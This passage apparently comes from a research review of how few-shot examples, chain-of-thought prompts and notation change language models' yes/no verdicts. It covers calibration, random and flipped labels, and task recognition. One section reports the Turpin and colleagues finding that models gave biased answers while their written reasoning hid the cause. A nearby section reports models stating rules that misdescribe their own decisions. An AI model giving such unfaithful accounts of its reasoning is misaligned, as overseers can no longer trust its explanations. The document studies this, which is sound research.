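Besides demonstrations and reasoning, a prompt's notation also affects the yes-rate, and changing it can have as large an effect as adding a set of worked examples. Ibragimov and colleagues asked models zero-shot about the same statements in logical symbols and in English. Claude 3 Haiku answered yes to 18.8% of the statements in symbols and 41.0% of those in English. For the January release of Mistral Small, the figures were 49.9% and 75.7%.

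### When a model gives only one answer

An older study shows that worked examples can have an extreme effect on weak models. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued that language models answer causal questions by repeating causal facts from their training text. In one test, they asked models 20 questions about chains of causes, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. They asked the questions first with no examples and then with up to eight worked examples, and reported each model's best chain-of-thought result.

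All three older models improved. GPT-3 went from 45% to 100%, Aleph Alpha's Luminous from 50% to 75%, and Meta's OPT from 20% to 80%. However, Zečević and colleagues found that the examples made Luminous and OPT answer only yes, or only no, in some of the CoT settings. A model that always says yes scores 75% on this test, the same as Luminous. Luminous's best result came with a single worked example, which can only show one answer. GPT-3's perfect score can't have come from a constant answer, because the correct answer to a quarter of the questions is no.

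OPT's original score was low partly because it tended to repeat the question instead of answering it. Examples can fix this by showing what an answer looks like, and the yes-rate may then rise simply because the model has started to give verdicts. Some newer models have similar problems with format. Hasan and colleagues had to restrict Qwen3-4B's output to yes or no because up to 96% of its unrestricted replies did not follow the format.

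GPT-4 already answered all 20 chain questions correctly without examples, although Zečević and colleagues warn that an earlier version of their paper may have been in its training data. On a second test of 15 questions, which used ordinary or invented words instead of letters, CoT raised its score from 13 to 15. They attribute this gain mostly to answer style, since GPT-4 stopped discussing alternatives and more readily gave a yes or no answer. They also say that it stopped bringing in outside information. The two explanations are hard to tell apart when the score rose by only two questions.

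Zečević and colleagues themselves argue that worked examples make such results ambiguous, because once the prompt contains the reasoning that solves the task, one can't tell whether a model understands the task or is copying the procedure.

### Strict and tolerant inference

The demonstrations in both of these studies closely resembled the test items. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) avoided this in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked 29 models whether one could infer a conclusion from premises containing "if", "must" or "might". Their few-shot examples were about "and" and "or". These examples clarified the task without showing how to judge the kinds of inference being tested.

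These examples raised accuracy on the uncontroversial inferences by an average of only 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and the change for individual models ranged from −8.0 to +12.5 points. Holliday and colleagues conclude that the models had already understood the task and that their errors had another cause. Telling the models to reason, without giving examples, improved the accuracy of all 29, by an average of 9.9 points.

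Their main comparison gives only accuracy, so the examples could also have changed the yes-rate. In the logic test, Mistral Large's yes-rate changed by 15 points with the July release while its accuracy stayed almost the same. But the direction is clear for one controversial inference. Suppose three teams are left in a tournament. The Lakers are far ahead, the Warriors have some chance and the Celtics have almost none. It is certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. The Warriors probably won't win. It doesn't follow that if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics probably will, because if the Lakers lost, the winner would probably be the Warriors. The models that did best on the other inferences all accepted this one zero-shot. They accepted it less often when they reasoned first, though most still did so at high rates.

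Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same experimental design but found that CoT had the opposite effect on accuracy. They tested 28 models on inferences that are reasonable but not certain. For instance, "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" support the conclusion that Tweety flies, unless one learns that Tweety is a penguin. Few-shot prompts helped some models a little. But among models that scored above 75% zero-shot, CoT lowered accuracy by an average of 11.1%, with a standard deviation of 15.7% across models. Some of the drop may be regression to the mean, because these models were selected for their high zero-shot scores.

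The opposite results may have the same cause. Most of the inferences in Kirkpatrick and Sterken's set should be answered yes, but only by a standard that allows for exceptions. If reasoning makes a model apply a stricter standard, it will correctly reject more of the fallacies in Holliday and colleagues' test, but it will also reject more of the reasonable assumptions about Tweety, which is wrong by the answer key. The yes-rate would fall in both cases. This would also fit Kou and colleagues' finding that most models read "some" more literally when they think first. The explanation is a conjecture, because an accuracy score doesn't show which answers changed. If it is right, reasoning makes a yes less likely in the bakery example, unless the demonstrations favour yes.

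### Graded judgements and stated rules

A yes/no answer doesn't show how close a model was to giving the other answer. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, asked for ratings from 0 to 100 instead. They tested four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families on 144 conditional sentences, each set in a short everyday scenario. In some sentences the first part supports the second, as in "If Nicole sunbathes on the beach, then she will get sunburned". In others the first part counts against the second or has nothing to do with it. All four models rated the sentences zero-shot and after three examples, and the two larger ones also rated them with CoT.

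People care about both the probability of the second part given the first and the connection between them. Zero-shot, Llama 3.1 70B responded strongly to the probability but barely to the connection. In Orth and colleagues' statistical model, a supporting connection raised its ratings by only 1 point compared with an irrelevant one. This effect grew to 19 points with three examples and 31 with CoT. For Qwen2.5-72B, the effect was already 30 points zero-shot and changed little with three examples (28) or CoT (35). Qwen's average rating of supported sentences also hardly changed, from 66 zero-shot to 65 with three examples and 64 with CoT. So the prompts could make a model more sensitive to a distinction without making it more accepting overall.

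People's ratings rise most steeply with probability when the first part supports the second. After few-shot or CoT prompts, the ratings by Llama 3.1 70B instead rose most steeply when the first part counted against the second. Orth and colleagues suspect that their three randomly chosen examples caused this bias, and they suggest using a balanced set of nine. The change in the models' judgements in their study may therefore partly reflect which examples were in the prompt.

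If examples work by conveying a rule, stating the rule explicitly might have a more predictable effect. Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neither True nor False*, using seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. According to many linguists, if three of five patients improved, "The patients improved" is neither true nor false, and the same goes for "The patients didn't improve". One prompt asked the models to answer True, False or Neither, and another also stated this rule.

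The rule had opposite effects on different models. Yi-1.5-9B answered Neither to both sentences in 56% of scenarios, up from 1%, and called the positive sentence true in 10%, down from 39%. But Llama 3.1 8B called both sentences false in 99% of scenarios, up from 54%, although the prompt stated that they were neither true nor false. Nakshbandi and colleagues also found that instructions to reason or to list each member of the group had unstable effects that differed between models. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model will apply a rule just because the prompt contains it.

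### Voting and newer models

Comparisons that also include self-consistency appear rare. Wang and colleagues report scores for ordinary few-shot prompting, CoT and self-consistency on several tests besides RTE. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, PaLM scored 71.3% with ordinary few-shot prompting, 74.2% with CoT and 78.4% with self-consistency. On e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, CoT lowered the score from 85.8% to 81.0%, and self-consistency raised it to 88.4%. They published no yes-rates for these tests either.

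The evidence on few-shot prompts mostly comes from models from 2022 to early 2025 and from tasks in logic, causation and meaning. Little of it covers moral judgements or judgements about what people believe. The studies of newer models don't test the effect of few-shot demonstrations, because Hasan and colleagues used only zero-shot prompts, and Kou and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning but not the demonstrations.

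Prompts probably change the yes-rate less in models trained to reason at length, provided the task has a definite answer. Ibragimov and colleagues also ran a harder test of 200 logical statements, again half true, and gave the reasoning models no examples. OpenAI's o3-mini said yes to 33.5% of the statements at its lowest effort setting and 59.0% at medium effort. At high effort, it said yes to 52.5% and was 96.5% accurate. OpenAI's o1, at its highest setting, said yes to 50.5% and was 98.5% accurate. A model that makes so few errors can't have a yes-rate far from the share of statements that are true, whatever examples it sees. On items like the bakery question, where the answer key is open to dispute, a capable model could still move from no to yes without making a logical mistake.

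## What does a model take from answered examples?

Many few-shot prompts contain only questions and answers, with no reasoning in between. Such examples can change a model's verdicts in four ways. They show the format of an answer, such as a single "yes" or "no". Their balance of labels can also affect the verdict, and both demonstrations before the bakery question end in "yes". They can indicate which of the tasks the model already knows it should perform, which researchers call task recognition. Finally, they can teach the model a new mapping from questions to answers, which researchers call task learning.

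Only task recognition fits the idea that examples elicit a judgement. In task learning, the model infers a rule from the examples. An uneven mix of labels can produce a response bias, and a clearer format may turn rambling replies into verdicts, as it probably did for OPT on the causal questions. All four effects can raise the yes-rate on the same test. To tell them apart, researchers have reordered the examples, paired them with wrong answers, or replaced the answers with meaningless words. Most of these experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used models that are now obsolete, but researchers still use the designs.

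### The balance and order of the answers

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, showed GPT-3 models a few sentences from film reviews, each labelled Positive or Negative, and asked for the label of a new one. With the 2.7-billion-parameter model, changing only the order of four examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. They traced this instability to three biases:

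- Majority label bias: the model favours the answer that is most common in the prompt. After a single example, it often just repeats that example's label, so accuracy can be lower with one example than with none.
- Recency bias: the model favours answers near the end of the prompt. After three Positive examples and then one Negative, it answered Negative nearly 90% of the time, although half of the test sentences were positive.
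- Common token bias: the model favours words that are frequent in its training text. On a balanced test with 14 topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

The first two biases come from the examples in the prompt, while the third can also affect a zero-shot answer. In the bakery example, most of the labels are yes and so is the last one, so either bias could produce the new verdict without changing how the model judges inferences.

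Reordering the examples is an easy check, because neither a latent judgement nor a rule that fits all the examples should depend on their order. If one example ended in yes and the other in no, and swapping them changed the verdict on the bakery, recency bias would be a likely cause. Zhao and colleagues give a pair of film reviews for which the swap lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

Larger models were steadier on some tasks. With four examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 93.6% on the film reviews, and the small one averaged 59.1%. But on a test with six types of question, the larger model's accuracy fell from 60.2% to 45.6% when the number of examples rose from four to eight.

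### Correcting the bias with an empty question

Zhao and colleagues found that the three biases mostly shift the probabilities of all items towards the same answer. With one prompt, the model labelled far too many sentences Positive. In signal detection terms, its criterion was wrong but its sensitivity was good, since raising the probability threshold for Positive from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate.

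The size of the shift can be estimated without any labelled data. The user keeps the examples and replaces the test item with a content-free string such as "N/A". After one negative and one positive example, a GPT-3 model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive, although there was nothing to judge. The correction, called contextual calibration, divides the probability of each answer by its probability for the content-free input. For a yes/no question, with the results rescaled to sum to one, this gives

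p′(yes) = [p(yes)/q(yes)] / [p(yes)/q(yes) + p(no)/q(no)]

where p is the probability for the real question and q the probability for the content-free one.

Suppose that, after the two demonstrations, the model gives yes a probability of 0.70 for the empty question and 0.65 for the bakery question (invented figures). Dividing each answer's probability for the bakery question by its probability for the empty question gives 0.65/0.70 = 0.93 for yes and 0.35/0.30 = 1.17 for no. The corrected probability of yes is 0.93/(0.93 + 1.17) = 0.44, so the answer changes from yes to no. The prompt had made yes more likely for any question, and the content of the bakery question made yes slightly less likely.

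After this correction, the model outputs yes only when its original probability of yes is above 0.70. Like Bhatt and Ivanova's correction, this one changes only the criterion.

Calibration helped most where the bias was large. With eight examples, it raised the small GPT-3 model's accuracy on film reviews from 54.0% to 82.0%. On RTE, which tests inferences like the one in the bakery example, calibration changed the largest model's accuracy by less than two points, whatever the number of examples. That model scored between 58% and 66%, so a general bias towards one answer was probably not its main problem.

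The result also depends on the content-free string. On the film reviews, calibrating with "the" gave 69.1% and calibrating with "the man." gave 79.4%, so Zhao and colleagues average over three strings. When the question is whether B follows from A, replacing both with "N/A" would make a lean towards yes correct, because every statement follows from itself. Using two different nonsense strings would avoid this.

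### Random answers in the examples

Calibration can remove a general tendency to answer yes, but it can't show whether the model learned anything from the pairing of questions and answers. To test this, researchers change the answers in the examples and score the model against the original answer key. The table gives the expected results in two extreme cases.

| Change to the examples | The model only recognises a known task | The model relies only on the examples |
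|---|---|---|
| Random answers | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls to chance |
| Every answer flipped | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls towards zero |
| Meaningless words as answers | Accuracy falls to chance | The model uses the new words correctly |

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models prompts with 16 examples, each paired with an answer drawn at random from the possible ones. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3 with 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. For nearly all models, performance fell by no more than five points compared with correct answers. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and in most cases the models still did better than with no examples.

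Other features of the examples mattered more. When the random answers were arbitrary English words instead of the task's own labels, performance fell by a further 5 to 16 points for models scored in the usual way, by the probability of each answer given the question. Replacing the questions with unrelated sentences lowered most models' performance by 3 to 16 points. Examples without the question-and-answer format improved performance little over giving no examples, or made it worse.

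Min and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned the link between questions and answers in pretraining, and that the examples helped them locate it. This strongly supports the elicitation reading. If wrong answers in the right format produce nearly the same verdicts as correct ones, the verdicts can't depend much on a rule inferred from those answers.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply published within months, argues that averages over many datasets had hidden large effects in some of them. It fits a straight line to accuracy as the share of correct answers in the examples rises from 0% to 100%. Across 17 classification datasets, the average slope was 0.309, so going from all correct to all wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 31 points on average. Slopes for individual datasets ranged from just below zero to 0.815, the highest being for a hate speech test. With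 GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, accuracy on that test differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong examples.

The disagreement comes partly from how answers were scored. Many of the headline results by Min and colleagues used "channel" scoring, which measures how probable the question is given each answer, and *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* confirms that this makes models less sensitive to wrong labels. It also comes partly from tasks the models could hardly do. Where the slope was below 0.1, the models struggled to beat chance even with correct examples, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much. Min and colleagues also acknowledge exceptions in their own data, including a drop of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on financial news.

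The answers in the examples may therefore matter for a new judgement task. To find out, an experimenter has to run the random-label test on that task, and the result is informative only if the model does well with correct labels.

### Flipped and meaningless answers

Random answers follow no consistent rule, so a model that ignores them may still be able to learn a rule from better examples. Flipped answers follow a rule that contradicts the model's usual judgement on every item.

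In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels on the examples for six two-label tasks, including sentiment and inference, with 16 examples per class. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% when every example was mislabelled, so about 77% of its answers followed the flipped rule. Small models largely ignored the flipped labels, and the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell only to chance.

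To follow the flipped labels, a model still has to tell the items apart. If its errors were equally common on both kinds of item, text-davinci-002's d′ went from about +2.6 to −1.5. A large negative d′ means that the model distinguishes the items but gives the opposite answers, whereas it would be zero if the model could no longer distinguish them. The examples replaced the model's verdicts, but the new ones depended on a distinction it could already make.

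The same study replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". A model can't know from pretraining that "foo" means negative, so it has to learn this from the examples. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. On RTE, PaLM with 8 or 62 billion parameters stayed near chance, and only the 540-billion-parameter version did well. In yes/no tasks, meaningless labels also remove any preference for the words "yes" and "no". But a model may then fail because it didn't learn the new labels, even if it can make the judgement.

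Versions of PaLM trained to follow instructions were better at learning from examples labelled "foo" and "bar" than versions without this training. But when every label was flipped, their accuracy never fell clearly below chance, while the other versions fell as low as 31%. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's ability to learn a mapping, but increases its reliance on what labels normally mean even more. Almost all chat models are now instruction-tuned, so results from earlier base models may overstate how easily examples can reverse their answers.

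Later studies mostly found that models have difficulty learning flipped labels. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels even when the prompt was filled with examples. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that when Yes and No are swapped, prompting with examples "struggles severely" and fine-tuning works much better. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels for financial news than to adopt a persona.

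Two studies from late 2025 seem to disagree about whether small models can learn flipped labels from examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* argues that they "cannot flip their labels". Eight correct examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight tasks from 69.5% to 79.3%, while flipped examples lowered it. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reports that all its models, including some with only about 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks such as hate speech detection.

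The two studies may be using different standards. The second scores models against the flipped labels and checks whether their scores improve with more examples. A model whose agreement with the flipped labels rose from 10% to 45% would have learned something from the examples, but most of its verdicts would still be the original ones. Neither result settles what the much larger models of 2026 would do.

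*Semantic Anchors* reports its largest gain from correct examples on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, where accuracy rose from 40.6% to 78.4%. A score below 50% on a two-way test suggests that the model leaned heavily towards one answer at first, so some of the gain may come from a change in its criterion for choosing between the two answers.

### Recognising a task and learning one

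Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced the terms task recognition and task learning in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. By their definition, a model can recognise a task even from examples without correct labels. Models in the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families scored well above chance through task recognition alone, but it didn't improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning emerged in larger models and kept improving with more examples.

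This suggests a check for a yes/no judgement. If the verdicts stop changing after one or two examples, recognition is the more likely explanation. If they keep moving towards the examples' answers as more are added, the model is probably learning a mapping. Both can happen at once. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining.

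Many researchers describe recognition as Bayesian inference about a hidden task z. Given examples D and a new question x, the probability of an answer y is

P(y | x, D) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | D)

The model weighs the tasks it knows by how well each fits the examples, then answers according to those weights. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for these two steps inside models in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. In a small network trained on four regression tasks, the activations for the tasks gradually separated, and the network began to use a different method for each. Inserting the average activations from the wrong task made its predictions much worse. In Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models, the more clearly the activations showed which task the examples were about, the better the model did on that task.

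The formula shows what the two demonstrations could do in the bakery example. Suppose the model knows a strict and an everyday meaning of "infer". It answers yes for the bakery with probability 0.1 under the strict meaning and 0.9 under the everyday one. If the model starts with a weight of 0.4 on the everyday meaning, the probability of yes is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, so it answers no.

The answer to the bicycle and lamp examples is yes under both meanings, so they give the model no reason to change the weights. A yes that appears after these two examples is therefore more likely to come from the balance of labels, or from some looser rule, than from recognition of the everyday meaning. An example whose answer differs between the two meanings would have a large effect. Suppose a demonstration states that Tom ordered soup, and the answer given for the conclusion that he ate it is yes.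 That answer again has a probability of 0.9 under the everyday meaning and 0.1 under the strict one. The weight on the everyday meaning then rises to 0.36/0.42 = 0.86, and the probability of yes for the bakery rises to 0.79.

In the soup case, the example leads the model to make one of two judgements it could already make. Whether this counts as elicitation depends on the claim about the model. Its answer would show that it can judge everyday inferences, but not that it applies the everyday meaning by default.

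### New tasks from familiar parts

In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) propose the structured task hypothesis, that a model can combine tasks it knows from pretraining into a new one. They argue that neither recognition nor learning from scratch explains the evidence. They tested their hypothesis with LLaMA2 models on two sentiment tests and a news topic test.

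In the first experiment, researchers replaced each label with an arbitrary token like "foo" or "bar". Pretraining almost certainly didn't include these tasks, so a model that could only recognise known tasks should have failed. LLaMA2-70B performed near chance with few examples, but with more, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose above 80%.

The researchers then left the answers unchanged but put the rest of the text into a fixed code, including words such as "Review" and "Sentiment" that mark its parts. The coded questions contain the same information, so a model that learned the mapping from scratch should do about as well as before. LLaMA2-70B stayed near or below chance, however many examples it got. A simple statistical classifier trained on the same coded examples reached about 50%, compared with 41% for guessing.

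Li and colleagues explain the difference by composition. With changed answers, the model can do the familiar task first and then translate the result:

P(r | p) = Σ_s P(r | s) P(s | p)

Here p is the question, s is the ordinary answer, such as "positive", and r is the new answer. With coded questions, the first step is no longer familiar, so the model has no existing knowledge to build on.

Two further results fit this account. The better the model was at learning a translation by itself, the better it tended to do on the full task, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.42. Natural translations were also easier than arbitrary ones. On a test with 14 topics, LLaMA2-70B scored 95.8% when each label was replaced with a synonym, 84.5% with antonyms and 59.8% with random tokens.

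The evidence against learning from scratch is weaker than the evidence for composition. The statistical classifier did only nine points better than guessing, so the coded examples were hard to learn from by any method. Coded text is also unlike anything in the training data. Li and colleagues point out that they tested only one family of models.

If they are right, a model that gives flipped yes/no answers still makes its original judgement as an intermediate step, then switches to the opposite word. But examples can also lead a model to a different familiar task. The bicycle and lamp demonstrations fit the rule "say yes if B repeats several words from A". That rule also gives yes for the bakery pair, since both sentences mention Mill Street and Monday, and it involves no judgement about inference.

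### Which parts of a rule do models recover?

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, October 2026) suggests that a model would give an unreliable answer if asked which rule it took from the examples. The study used 48 made-up rules about items with seven or eight attributes, each of them low, medium or high. A rule might give yes if the first attribute is at least medium and the fifth is at most medium. Other rules required only one of several conditions, or a minimum number of them.

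Liu and colleagues gave four open models from 2024 and early 2025, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, 100 or 200 examples of each rule, half of them with the answer yes. They told the models how the conditions combined, but not what the conditions were. They also checked whether the examples fit only one possible rule, and found that they did for 47 of the 48 rules with 100 examples and for all 48 with 200.

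The models answered 67% to 83% of new items correctly. When the researchers asked them to state the rule and applied it to the same items, it gave the right answer for only 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The stated rules reversed about a third or more of the answers that the models had got right. Their main fault was including too many attributes. The models listed about seven on average, nearly all of the attributes, and none ever named exactly the ones that mattered. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help.

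This gap has at least two possible explanations. A model may follow a rule that it can't put into words, or it may have no rule and answer by how closely a new item resembles the examples. Either way, a model's account of how it decided the bakery question would be poor evidence of what it took from the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues leave the internal computation to future work.

The models did much better when the prompt also named the relevant attributes and their correct levels. They correctly stated 81% to 100% of the rules that required all conditions or any one of them, but the prompt already contained the whole answer. Adding one wrong level to each condition lowered the share of correct rules in 11 of 12 comparisons, for one model from 100% to 16%, although the examples were enough to expose the error. The models relied on the description more than on 100 or more examples that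 contradicted it. When a prompt has both an instruction and demonstrations, the instruction may therefore have more influence on what the model counts as a yes.

The study also shows that a few examples can leave many rules possible. For rules that required all of three conditions, a median of 1,013 other rules still fitted after five examples, 24 after twelve, and none after thirty. Prompts for judgement tasks often have fewer than ten examples, and natural language allows far more possible rules than this artificial setting. The examples can't pick out one rule by themselves, so the model's own preferences must strongly influence which rule it follows. Examples that match the answers the model would have given anyway don't change this. Flipped labels, or a case like the soup, can exclude the rule the model would otherwise have followed, and only then is it clear that the prompt has changed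 the standard for saying yes.

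## What does the reasoning in the examples add?

A few-shot CoT prompt adds worked reasoning to the answered examples. This reasoning might teach the model a procedure for solving the task. It might only show a style, so that the model writes out its steps using procedures it already knows. Or it might help simply because the model writes more text before it answers, which gives it more computation.

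Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by corrupting only the reasoning in the examples and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. If the model learns its procedure from the examples, it should do badly when the procedure is wrong. If it learns only a style, invalid reasoning that looks similar should work almost as well as valid reasoning. If only the presence of extra text matters, even irrelevant text should help.

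### Invalid reasoning in arithmetic

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), Boshi Wang, Sewon Min and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems and on Bamboogle, 125 factual questions that take more than one step. In one of their examples, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid chain of reasoning adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35. The invalid chain calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6. Both end in the correct answer, 39.

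Other versions of the prompt used the valid chains with their parts shuffled, or with their numbers and wording replaced by ones unrelated to the question. The table shows accuracy for GSM8K and an F1 score for Bamboogle. F1 allows credit for partly correct answers.

| Reasoning in the examples | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 39.4 |
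| Shuffled | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Irrelevant | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Examples with invalid reasoning still produced about three quarters as much improvement as valid ones. When the model answered correctly, its own reasoning was nearly always valid, so it had not copied the procedure in the examples. Boshi Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that the examples mainly elicit this skill. None of the changes significantly affected Flan-PaLM, which had been trained on worked reasoning for both kinds of task.

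The valid prompt scored nine points higher than the invalid one on GSM8K, so their claim that there is also little sign of a systematic difference between the two goes too far. On 196 of the problems, only one of the two prompts led to the correct answer. It was the valid prompt 134 times and the invalid one 62 times, which is very unlikely to be chance.

The results for irrelevant reasoning are hard to explain by extra text alone. When the examples reasoned about something irrelevant, such as Patricia's hair when the question was about chocolates, the model wrote irrelevant chains in 15 of the 20 outputs the researchers checked. It also did worse on GSM8K than with no reasoning. So the model imitated the examples when they strayed from the question, but not when their logic was bad.

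Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks that were difficult for earlier models. They used one model, OpenAI's Codex, with three examples per task. In one invalid chain, they wrote that English doesn't permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" means "not True". Averaged over all the tasks, Codex scored slightly lower with invalid reasoning than with valid reasoning, but higher than with examples that gave only answers, though no kind of prompt was best on every task. They also found mistakes in three of the supposedly valid prompts other researchers had published, including the claim that −61 × −3 is 123.

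We can learn little about judgement tasks from these averages. Schaeffer and colleagues note that CoT had helped Codex mainly on algorithmic tasks, with small gains or losses on natural-language tasks. Their invalid chains could also contain useful information. For example, the one about double negatives begins by correctly stating the order in which to evaluate the expression.

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) later reported a similar result on another algorithmic task, decoding shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 did about as well when the demonstration contained many errors as when it didn't.

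### A yes/no task where wrong reasoning does harm

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, divided the contents of a worked example into three parts:

- Symbols are the things the model reasons about, such as numbers, dates or the names of athletes.
- Patterns are equations, or sentence forms that recur in every example.
- Text is the remaining wording, which connects the symbols and patterns.

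They then changed one part at a time in the examples and left the test questions as they were. A fuller version of the study followed, by Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh (2023), in *What makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?*

In one task, the model has to judge, yes or no, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line." The worked example states that Murray is a basketball player and that being perfect from the line is part of basketball, so the answer is yes. The table compares this task with GSM8K for the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM.

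| Examples | GSM8K | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.1% | 71.1% |
| Original reasoning | 27.4% | 93.7% |
| Symbols: Greek letters for numbers, "ACTIVITY" for the action | 25.7% | 92.1% |
| Symbols: decimals for whole numbers, invented players and actions | 28.2% | 79.7% |
| Patterns: nothing else kept | 10.0% | 74.1% |
| Patterns: false equations, wrong sports | 24.4% | 46.0% |
| Text: unusual word order | 23.2% | 68.3% |

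False equations such as 5 + 4 = 7 in the examples lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K by only three points. But with examples in which Murray was a soccer player and free throws were part of soccer, accuracy on the sports task fell by almost 48 points, to 25 points below the score with no reasoning.

Madaan and colleagues explain the contrast by how clear each task is without the reasoning. A math problem states what to find, and false sums in the examples don't obscure that. "Plausible" is much vaguer. The model has to infer from the examples that a sentence counts as plausible if the athlete and the action belong to the same sport, and wrong facts make this harder. Wrong date calculations and wrongly ordered numbers did no real harm on two other tasks whose goals are also clear from the question.

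Another possibility is that the model understood the examples and did what they showed, which was to assign athletes and actions to sports without regard to the facts. Comparing the two sports would then be useless, and accuracy would fall to about 50%. A change in response bias could also contribute, but the published scores for this test don't include how often the model answered yes. If either of the first two explanations is right, the reasoning in the examples supplied part of the rule the model used to judge new sentences.

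The word "infer" in the bakery question is about as vague as "plausible". The chains in the two demonstrations could affect the verdict by suggesting how close the link between A and B has to be.

The unusual word order also affected the two tasks differently. The altered examples contained sentences like "A basketball player, Jamal Murray is", so the model learned to name the sport before the athlete. Madaan and colleagues suggest that this order makes the model commit to an answer before writing the information that leads to it. If they are right, a chain of thought helps partly because each step can use the ones before it.

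### When the answer is always (A)

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, preceded by worked examples. In the biased version of the prompt, they left the reasoning in the examples intact but reordered the options so that the correct one was always "(A)". The models' answers to new questions shifted towards (A), even when (A) was wrong. Their written reasoning supported the answers they gave and did not mention the pattern.

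This is the clearest case of a model learning an answering rule from examples. An option's position has nothing to do with whether it is correct, so the model can't already have believed that (A) was right for each of these questions. Reordering the options also leaves the questions and the logic of the examples unchanged, so the extra (A) answers must come from the pattern of answers in the examples. In the bakery example, by contrast, the model may have been inclined to say yes anyway.

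"Always answer (A)" is an unusually crude rule, and in practice it is equivalent to a response bias towards (A). The experiment shows that a model can pick up such a rule while writing reasoning that seems to be about the question, so nobody can rule out an induced rule by checking that the chain never mentions one. But the experiment doesn't show that a model would pick up a subtler standard, such as a looser meaning of "infer", from a balanced set of examples.

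### Does a negative word lead to "no"?

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation*, used the sports task to test how models answer when asked whether a sentence is implausible. They invented athletes and sports, such as "turboglide", so that the models couldn't rely on facts from training. They also supplied the reasoning for each test item, so the model only had to add yes or no. Each prompt had three examples, including at least one yes and one no.

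The correct answer was "no" for about half of the items. The table gives the share of "no" answers, with accuracy in brackets, for five of the 14 models in the main experiment. The figures are averages over ten pairs of words like "plausible" and "implausible".

| Model | Examples and item ask "plausible?" | Examples and item ask "implausible?" | Examples ask "plausible?", item asks "implausible?" |
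|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 10.2% (59.7%) | 14.3% (62.9%) | 95.0% (44.5%) |
| BLOOM | 61.3% (89.2%) | 0.0% (50.5%) | 99.9% (49.4%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.7% (59.8%) | 22.3% (72.8%) | 87.1% (36.6%) |
| LLaMA-30B | 35.4% (84.9%) | 50.1% (99.0%) | 50.2% (4.9%) |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% (56.7%) | 41.9% (92.3%) | 77.6% (66.6%) |

In the last column, the examples contain no negative words, so they can't have taught the models to link such words with "no". Yet OPT-175B and BLOOM answered "no" almost every time, so the link probably comes from their training.

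The examples still made a difference. When they also asked whether sentences were implausible, OPT-175B seldom said no and BLOOM never did. So "implausible" led to "no" only when it followed examples about what is plausible. These two models may have been reacting to the contrast between the question and the examples. GPT-3.5 shows little sign of any link between "implausible" and "no", because it said no about as often when the prompt contained no negative word.

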